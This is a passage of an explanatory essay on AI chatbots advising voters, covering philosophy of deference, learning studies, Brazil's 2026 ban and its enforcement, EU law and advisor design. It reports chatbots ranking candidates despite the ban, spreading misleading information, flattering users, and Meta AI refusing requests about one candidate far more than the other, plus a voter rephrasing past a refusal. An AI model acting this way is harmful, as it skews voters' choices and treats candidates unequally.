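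David Enoch, another philosopher, replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that refusing to defer can be selfish. In one of his examples, a person must decide whether to support a war and knows that a friend has judged past wars more reliably. If he relies on his own judgment, he is more likely to support an unjust war, which would harm other people. Enoch accepts that someone who defers may miss out on something valuable, such as understanding, but he denies that a person may put others at greater risk of being wronged to get it.

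Enoch's argument applies even to a single vote. Suppose the better of two parties would leave each of 50 million people £100 better off, and switching one vote from the worse party to the better has a one-in-ten-million chance of changing the result. The switch is then worth £500 to the country on average. An advisor that raises a voter's chance of choosing the better party from 55% to 74%, like the well-aligned one in the earlier worked example, benefits the country by £95 on average. A voter who turned down the advice for the sake of her own understanding would do so at other people's expense.

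This holds only if she has good reason to think the advisor is more reliable than she is, including on the moral part of the question. Voters can't easily tell whether this is true of a chatbot. Enoch's principle would also count against deferring to an advisor so widely followed that its mistakes decided elections, because that could raise the risk to others.

Both arguments allow a voter to ask for reasons and then decide. Enoch's is most convincing when the voter has no time to do this and would otherwise guess, as with the last few offices on a long ballot. Hills's is most convincing when the voter will face the question again and could think it through in an evening.

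### Judging from other people's standpoints

Hannah Arendt, the German-American political thinker, valued judgment for a different reason. In her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967), she wrote that people form a political opinion by imagining how a question looks from the positions of others who are absent. They then reach their own conclusion, without adopting those people's feelings or counting how many hold each view. In lectures from the same decade, she gave the example of looking at a slum dwelling and imagining having to live there. The resulting judgment may differ from the residents' judgment, since years of hardship may have dulled their outrage.

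On Hannah Arendt's account of judgment, someone voting on a homeless shelter in her street would think about it both as a person who might sleep there and as the owner of the shop next door. A chatbot can help by describing standpoints that had not occurred to her. If it also weighs them and tells her how to vote, she has not done the judging herself, even if the recommendation is correct. Arendt valued judging because it is how people come to share a world with those who disagree with them.

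Someone who votes as a chatbot advises, without reasons of her own, is still responsible for her vote because she chose to follow the advice. But she cannot explain her reasons or reconsider them. The chatbot cannot take over her responsibility, because it does not live in her town and has no vote to defend. *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, makes the related argument that an electorate's agency and accountability come from deciding together.

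Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, worries about an earlier stage, when citizens form their beliefs. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Grabina, 2023) summarises his argument that citizens need epistemic agency, meaning control over their beliefs and over how they form and revise them, to be political agents. He reasons that a vote or a speech expresses a person's will only if the beliefs behind it are in some sense her own. Coeckelbergh thinks AI can weaken this control in two ways. People who can no longer tell what is true may stop trusting their own ability to find out, and people who meet only views like their own are not prompted to revise them.

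He wrote mainly about social media and fake news, and concedes that it is unclear how much control anyone has over their beliefs. The point about revision also applies to chatbots that flatter their users. The other point may not apply to chatbots, since a patient one could restore the confidence of someone overwhelmed by the news.

The main reply to Hills, Arendt and Coeckelbergh is that most voters already defer to others. Andrew Sorota, who works on democratic innovation, accepts this in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, describing a "paradigm of deference" in which citizens state their preferences every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts. A man who has always voted as his father did loses no judgment by voting as a chatbot suggests, but Chris Johnson of Atlanta does lose something, because he used to compare the candidates himself with the help of the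 local newspaper.

How much citizens lose by relying on AI depends on how they made up their minds before, which surveys seldom cover. In the French survey of municipal voters, the 4% who had not known what to do until AI helped them probably lost little. People who once relied on a union or a party branch may lose more, because members can go to meetings and argue about what the group should recommend.

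### How influence could fade without anyone taking it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that citizens could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Economies and states have served people partly because they needed workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in others. For example, a company that no longer depends on its staff can lobby for laws that suit it without fear of a strike. Each step may look like a sensible saving, but the result could be very hard to reverse.

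Political scientists have seen something similar in states that depend on oil revenue, where governments need little tax from their citizens and tend to give them less say. Elections are an important exception, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour must still win their votes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, votes would become more important as other sources of influence declined, and it would matter more whether citizens had made up their own minds. If most of them voted as a few AI products advised, they would keep the right to vote but lose much of the control it gives them.

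Sorota argues that people who let machines decide small matters will struggle to take back control when the stakes are high, because their civic abilities will have wasted away, and he fears they would not notice this in time. He expects officials to lose their abilities too, with clerks no longer overruling a system partly because they have forgotten how. One of his examples of automated government is the Dutch welfare system, which falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud and helped bring down the government in 2021. He also cites Pew research showing that people open far fewer links when Google puts an AI summary above its results.

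These are arguments about where current trends could lead, and no one has measured a decline in human influence of this kind. AI could also strengthen citizens. A tenants' group that uses it to read a 400-page planning application has more influence over the council than it had before. Whether citizens lose influence depends largely on whether they keep using these tools to make demands of their institutions.

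### What voters learn from chatbots

The best-tested reply to all these worries is that people can learn from the advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran trials with 2,858 people in Britain. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the main trial, in which 1,147 people researched two of four topics, which included immigration and climate change. Some used a chatbot and others a search engine. Before and after the research, they rated their belief in true and false claims on a seven-point scale.

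Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones on the topics they had researched. They differed by 0.02 points (uncertainty range −0.09 to 0.13), so the study found no sign that either method taught more, although a small difference remains possible. Chatbot users finished their research in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for the other group. In a further trial, telling the chatbot to persuade or flatter users made no detectable difference to what they learned.

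American evidence is similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey tested knowledge of crime rates and vaccine safety in two nationally representative experiments. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, but not substantially more than those who used Google.

Chatbots seem to help people more when they know little about the parties. Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues gave a chatbot that drew on party platforms, speeches and voter guides to nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who supported no party. Macdonald (2026) reports that participants' knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by about 4 points on other issues. Their voting intentions hardly changed.

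Researchers have also built chatbots into voting advice applications. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), Zhu, Hartland and colleagues had 331 people in Germany use one in the week before the 2024 European election. It answered questions, presented up to ten policy statements for the user to respond to, and then ranked the parties. Participants gave a median answer of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they now understood the political landscape better. People without a degree had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain than people with a master's degree or higher. In interviews, some said that having to type a reply, unlike clicking a button, made them think about why they held a view.

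The study had no control group and did not test participants' knowledge. The participants were younger and more left-wing than the country as a whole, and 88% had already used Wahl-O-Mat. Some noticed that the chatbot repeated their opinions back to them, and Zhu and colleagues found that it reinforced views more often than it challenged them.

Feeling better informed is weak evidence of learning. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports three Dutch experiments that added a chatbot with prepared answers to a copy of StemWijzer. In the first two, with 93 students and a more varied group of 144 people, those who had the chatbot thought they knew more than those who used the plain version, but they did no better on factual questions. They did give fewer neutral or "no opinion" answers, which suggests that they understood the statements better. In the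 third, people used ordinary clickable explanations more often than the chatbot and rated the two about equally.

The largest experiment on voting guides mainly measured what voters thought and intended. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a chatbot that drew its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site on American elections. In a preregistered experiment (the researchers published their plan beforehand), 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either this guide or their usual sources before the 2024 election. Those with the guide were more likely to say they intended to vote, felt less hostile to the other party, and chose candidates closer to their own policy views.

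They also rated the guide as trustworthy and unbiased, according to *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026). The closer match with candidates is a benefit, and Atkinson and Saproza's test of Gemini on German voters suggests that it may be largest for those least interested in politics. But a voter can choose a better-matched candidate without understanding why the match is better, just as Eleanor came to believe that eating meat is wrong without understanding why.

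### What remains a week later

A Californian experiment from the same election tested what people could do once they no longer had access to the chatbot. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned 1,463 voters to either the official voter guide or a chatbot that answered only from that guide. Each participant then took a quiz on one of three ballot measures (the minimum wage, rent control or Proposition 36).

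With the source in front of them, chatbot users and guide users did equally well on basic questions. On questions whose answers lay deeper in the guide, guide users got about 76% right and chatbot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer, so the chatbot did not make them overconfident.

About a week later, 1,169 of them answered new questions without either source. Both groups scored around 66%. Their written reasons for how they meant to vote were also of similar quality, as rated by a language model whose scores agreed fairly well with two people's. The chatbot had therefore helped people find answers but not remember more. It also had not left them worse off than guide users, unlike the AI in the fraction experiments.

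The way people used the chatbot may explain why they remembered so little. About 35% of the exchanges began with a quiz question that the participant had pasted in, which is a poor way to learn the answer. Participants who chose to return to the chatbot during the week did score about 9 points higher on the second quiz. Those who returned to the printed-style guide did not score higher, but they gave better reasons for their votes. Because both groups chose to go back, these differences may reflect the kind of people they were rather than the effect of what they used.

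*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which a chatbot guided 152 people in the United States and India through political questions without giving the answers. Replies with more explanation were associated with larger gains in knowledge only when users engaged with them, for instance by reasoning or expressing doubt. Confidence rose with the amount of explanation even when users showed no such engagement. A voter who passively reads a good explanation may therefore become surer of her view without knowing more. The researchers inferred engagement indirectly, from the words people typed.

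### What people do with the time they save

Another reply is that citizens can spend the time saved on something more useful. Rikki Powers in Baltimore cut his preparation from about 20 hours to one. If he spent some of the other 19 at school board meetings, he would gain more of the education Mill had in mind than he lost by reading Claude's summaries.

The BallotBot experiment gives a little support to the idea that people may use the time a chatbot saves them to learn more about politics. Chatbot users spent about 44 seconds looking into a question of their own, compared with 25 seconds for guide users. At the end, about 12% of chatbot users opened information on another ballot measure, compared with 7% of guide users. But chatbot users were no more likely to return to their source during the following week, and the chatbot had no clear effect on whether they voted. The participants had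 also agreed to take a survey about politics, whereas people who turn to a chatbot because they are tired of politics may well spend the time they save on something else, which they are entitled to do.

### What no study has measured

No study has followed the same citizens through several elections, with and without an AI advisor. These experiments tested what users remembered at most a week after they used a chatbot. The losses that Mill, Sorota, and Kulveit and colleagues describe would take years to appear, so the existing results can neither confirm them nor rule them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* lists long-term effects as a subject for future research.

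The learning studies also tested people who were looking for information. None compared what voters learn from asking for facts with what they learn from asking whom to vote for. The fraction experiments suggest that this difference matters most. Most of the chatbots drew on checked sources or followed instructions to explain, while voters mostly use general products that will also give a finished answer. None of the studies tested Arendt's kind of judgment, for example by asking voters to describe a ballot measure as an opponent would see it.

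A better study would randomly give some citizens an AI advisor for two elections and withdraw it before a third. It would then compare how well they and a control group could explain their choices and respond to an unfamiliar proposal. The control group would be the hardest to arrange. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now have AI features, such as summaries of websites, so it is already difficult to find people who would prepare for three elections without AI.

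## How laws, companies and designers limit AI voting advice

Governments and companies have had to decide what AI advisors may tell voters before anyone has measured the long-term effects. Brazil banned AI voting advice ahead of its 2026 elections. The European Union has laws on risky AI systems and large online platforms, but none specifically for chatbots that advise voters. In most other countries, the main limits are the rules AI companies set for their own products.

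### Brazil's ban

The Superior Electoral Tribunal (TSE) runs Brazil's elections and writes rules for them. In January 2026 its head, Justice Cármen Lúcia, warned that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), adopted in March, forbids AI providers to rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or coalitions. It also forbids them to express opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone in the election, directly or indirectly. Both rules apply even when the user asks for advice.

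A chatbot may still explain how voting works or describe a candidate's programme. But the ban covers comparisons as well as recommendations, so a chatbot that told a voter like Chris Johnson which candidate was the most libertarian would probably break it. An AI tool that ranked parties by a published rule would also break it on a literal reading, even if its rankings were accurate.

The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) tested how seven chatbots behaved before and after the ban. For ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), researchers opened a new free account on each service and put each question in a fresh conversation. They asked, for example, whom to vote for as president, and which candidate was best for the economy or for governor of Bahia. The March test came just before the tribunal published the ban, and ITS Rio repeated it in May. Lourenço (2026), in *IAs violam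 regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas*, reports the results for July, when the test covered the races for governor in all 27 states and federal units. The table gives the share of answers that ranked candidates:

| Chatbot | March, before the ban | May | July, president | July, governors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 100% | 81% |
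| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 67% | 100% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 67% | 85% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 50% | 81% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 81% | 93% |

The ban did not stop the practice, but it is unlikely to have caused the increase. Much of the rise between March and May came from Meta AI, which had blocked electoral questions until Meta replaced the model behind it in April. The figures for single chatbots are rough, because each is based on about a dozen questions in the first two tests and about six for the presidential column in July.

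The figures also depend on a broad definition of ranking. ITS Rio found the resolution's four verbs unclear, and no court had yet interpreted them, so it counted any ordering of candidates, on any basis. A chatbot that listed candidates by their standing in the polls therefore counted as breaking the rule, although newspapers publish such lists every week. Other cases were closer to advice. Claude often declined to pick the best candidate and then listed the candidates in a hierarchy. Grok began its answer about Ceará by calling Ciro Gomes the "strongest" candidate in the polls.

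In August the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all recommended candidates and gave false or misleading information, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026). By October the chatbots seem to have become more careful. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) describes a study by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university, in which they avoided recommending anyone. But in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both leading candidates, they named President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva before his rival Flávio Bolsonaro. Caparroz adds that this is not a sign of political preference, and a newspaper might also name a sitting president first. A ban on "prioritising" candidates is hard to obey literally, because any answer that lists candidates has to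 name one of them first.

Bolsonaro won the first round on 4 October with 47% to Lula's 45% (Harrison and Leme, 2026, *Poll Tracker*), and the two went to a runoff on 25 October. None of these tests measured whether chatbots had changed anyone's vote.

### Enforcing the ban

The resolution requires companies to file compliance plans, and the TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) set the terms for them in late July, little more than two months before the vote. According to Souza (2026), in *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026*, OpenAI's plan lists safeguards against voting recommendations. OpenAI also promises no political advertising, but warns that these measures cannot guarantee error-free answers. Google, Meta, X and several other companies also filed plans, but Souza does not list Anthropic, DeepSeek or Perplexity among them. The tribunal was still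 reviewing the plans in mid-September. By then, electoral prosecutors had opened a procedure on AI companies suspected of breaking the rules, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*.

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment came from a lawsuit about social media. A coalition of parties accused Meta of restricting the reach of the coalition's posts, and the tribunal gave Meta 17 instructions, including one to make Meta AI apply the same criteria to both presidential candidates. Three days before the runoff, Fontes (2026) reported in *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE* that prosecutors had asked for a fine because Meta had not complied.

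Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other before Meta corrected it, according to Meta's own data, cited in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). After the runoff, the judge in charge of the case, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, voted to fine Meta 7.5 million reais for obeying the tribunal late, incompletely and without enough transparency. He did not find that Meta had meant to help either side, and he relied on the duty to treat candidates equally, not on the ban on advice. The case shows a danger in any rule that encourages companies to refuse political requests, because refusing unevenly is itself a form of bias.

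Legal experts quoted by The Rio Times (2026) thought that Brazil's election rules on AI put too much burden on social media companies and too little on AI developers, and that the fines were too low to deter abuse.

### Whether a ban deprives less informed voters of help

Erikson argues that Brazil's ban goes too far, because party programmes and candidate websites are useful mainly to people who already know something about politics, whereas chatbots answer almost any question at the user's own level and without judging them. Yamil Velez makes a similar point in the New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. He says chatbots have to be compared with the alternative, and few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. The German test of Gemini supports this argument, since the least interested voters stood to gain the most.

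Defenders of a ban can answer that it removes only the recommendation. A voter can still ask what a party wants to do about hospitals, and a chatbot can help her choose without naming anyone. When asked about the best candidate for governor of Pernambuco, DeepSeek suggested comparing the candidates' proposals, experience, alliances and priorities. The voters who most need help are also the least able to notice bad advice, and they would have followed the chatbots that misjudged Dutch and Hungarian parties. Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026) describes ChatVote, the tribunal's own assistant, which answers practical questions about topics such as polling places and the electoral calendar.

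This answer is only partly convincing. Someone who doesn't know the candidates' proposals gains little from being told to compare them, because comparing them is the step she finds hardest. ChatVote does not do it for her, and voting advice applications, which do, often fail to reach her. A ban that chatbots follow only partly may even widen the gap, because a confident user can rephrase the question until she gets an answer, as Mia Taylor did in Los Angeles, while a less practised user may accept the first refusal.

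The case for a ban therefore depends on how bad the advice is. Supporters of small parties lose little from a ban if a chatbot sends most of them to the wrong party, but voters lose help that is hard to replace if it matches them to parties about as well as a published rule would. A law could instead allow advice from systems that pass an accuracy test. Simon reports that Liberties favours this approach and wants companies to give personalised voting advice only if they meet high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability, and otherwise to send users to official election sites or trusted voting advice tools.

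### European Union law

The EU's AI Act (2024) does not ban voting advice, but its Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. This excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

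Whether a general-purpose chatbot falls into this category depends largely on the word "intended". Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies, for example in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A party that builds a chatbot to win over undecided voters has clearly chosen a purpose that fits the category, even if it uses another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic present their chatbots as general assistants that do not tell people how to vote, so they have a good argument that their chatbots fall outside it. A regulator could reply that a company cannot rely on a disclaimer if it knowingly lets its chatbot give voting advice. A dedicated AI voting advisor is a harder case than either, because its makers want to inform voters' choices without pushing them towards a party.

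Other parts of EU law apply to the large chatbots more directly, though less precisely. As Simon explains, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, including harm to democratic processes. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections. Chatbots do not fit neatly into that law's categories, because a chatbot that searches the web for candidates resembles a search engine but also writes a single personalised answer, which search engines traditionally did not.

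Neither set of duties includes a standard for matching voters to parties. A company could thoroughly assess election risks while its chatbot kept recommending the wrong party to a third of its users. The European approach takes no help away from voters, but it leaves them exposed to errors while regulators work out which law applies. In the meantime, a public authority can at least issue a warning, as the Dutch data protection authority did when it advised voters not to use chatbots for voting advice.

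### What the companies promise

Company rules can change faster than laws and apply in every country at once. Anthropic has said that people who ask about politics should get balanced "responses that help them reach their own conclusions", and that it trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and rigour. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Google trains Gemini to avoid political answers that could expose a bias. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "monitor bias in our models to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral".

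NPR also followed a conversation that shows where such rules become hard to apply. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. It had earlier refused to discuss politics with him. This time it said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could research the candidates using criteria he chose. Johnson said he usually votes Republican, but chooses a Democrat or a third party if the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement.

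Under a rule like that, someone still has to decide whether the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito belongs to the movement, and that decision determines the vote. ChatGPT listed her support for the Trump administration's border policies among her positions on immigration. The facts it selected could decide a user's vote without any recommendation. A promise not to tell people how to vote therefore prevents direct endorsements but leaves most of the influence in place.

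Voters also have no way to enforce these promises. A company can rewrite its rules during a campaign. In about two months, Meta AI went from blocking electoral questions to ranking candidates in every tested answer. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell what biases might shape the answers.

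### Designing a better advisor

Some weaknesses of AI voting advice come from the way developers build the product, and they could change it without a new law.

A developer could separate the conversation from the matching. The chatbot would help the voter put her views and priorities into words, and a published formula would then compare them with a verified table of party positions. The formula would always produce the same ranking from the same answers, whereas Gemini named a different party for 15% of German voters when researchers ran the test again. The tool could match voters only on issues in its table, so a voter worried about her town's hospital might get no help. The chatbot could also make mistakes when turning her words into numbers, so she should be able to see and correct the numbers.

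Answers tied to sources let voters check the facts and can show where a candidate has published little. When Adam Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT replied that it had avoided assigning typical Democratic positions to Rachel Fetty Anderson, Capito's opponent, because she had published few details. But citations help only if the sources are reliable. In Brazil, the share of answers that cited official sources rose from 12% in March to 30% in May, yet Meta AI also cited social media posts. Perplexity presented odds from the betting market Polymarket beside opinion polls, although a 43.65% chance of winning is not comparable with a 39.7% share of voting intentions. Campaigns can also exploit chatbots' reliance on sources, and American strategists are already publishing more material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points.

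An advisor could also set out the main considerations and ask the voter how much each matters before it names a party. In July, for the first time in the Brazilian tests, ChatGPT responded with criteria instead of a ranked list of names when asked whom to vote for as president. Voters who weigh the considerations this way have reasons they can explain and reconsider. But this takes longer, and speed was the reason Scottish voters most often gave for using chatbots. Long conversations full of facts were also the most persuasive in the British experiments, so this format would make a slanted advisor better at swaying voters.

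Showing several ranked options would let a voter see how close the alternatives are. A voter who matches one party at 71% and another at 70% should not treat the first as the answer, but a single recommendation encourages her to. A ranked list can still mislead by leaving candidates out. Few of the Brazilian chatbots mentioned presidential candidates with little support in the polls, such as Samara Martins and Hertz Dias. But a complete list of California's 61 candidates for governor would be too long to be useful. The developer has to decide where to cut the list and should publish the rule used.

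Consulting several advisors protects a voter less than it seems to. Suppose two advisors, choosing between two options, are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they share some errors, and both are right 70% of the time and both wrong 10%, they are right only 87.5% of the time when they agree. Disagreement is more useful, because the voter then knows that one of them is mistaken and that she should look further.

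### Advertising

A company that sells advertising has a reason to steer conversations towards topics its advertisers want to discuss. Erikson warns that a chatbot could slip sponsored political content into its answers, or let a campaign present different values to different groups of voters. Many countries already require political advertisements to name whoever authorised them, and Erikson would also make chatbots show when and how an advertiser had targeted a message. An EU regulation already requires such disclosures, and major platforms responded by refusing all political advertising in the EU.

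A ban on political advertising in chatbots is simpler to state than a disclosure rule, and OpenAI promised such a ban for Brazil. It removes the most obvious way to buy influence over voting advice, but an oil company's advertisement about energy prices may not count as political, and campaigns can still shape the web pages that chatbots read. Advertising also helps pay for free services, which poorer voters are most likely to depend on. A narrow rule that keeps all advertising out of conversations about elections would protect voters and lose little revenue, since such conversations are a tiny share of the total.

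### Independent audits

These limits all depend on someone checking what chatbots tell people. In Brazil, ITS Rio collects chatbots' answers every day about the presidential race and the 27 contests for governor, and researchers, journalists and public institutions can ask for access. A daily record lets people notice when a company changes its chatbot during a campaign.

Such tests have limits. ITS Rio collects the daily answers through the interface that companies provide for software developers, and those answers may differ from what people see in the app. Using fresh accounts keeps earlier chats from affecting the results, but it may miss flattery that comes partly from a real user's earlier chats. The results also depend on what auditors decide to count, and ITS Rio's headline figure would be lower if it excluded lists based on polls.

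Erikson proposes that an independent public agency oversee audits. Where none exists, governments or companies would fund universities and civil society groups to do them. She also suggests requiring companies to hire outside auditors, although an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Few voters would read the results, but journalists would report them, as they did with the Dutch authority's test. Companies could then fix problems faster than a legislature could act.

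Outside testing cannot find everything. Figures that Meta supplied under a court order revealed Meta AI's unequal refusals, but some of the material was in a foreign language, grouped together or too general to check. Auditors will therefore need a legal right to companies' own records, in a form they can use before election day.
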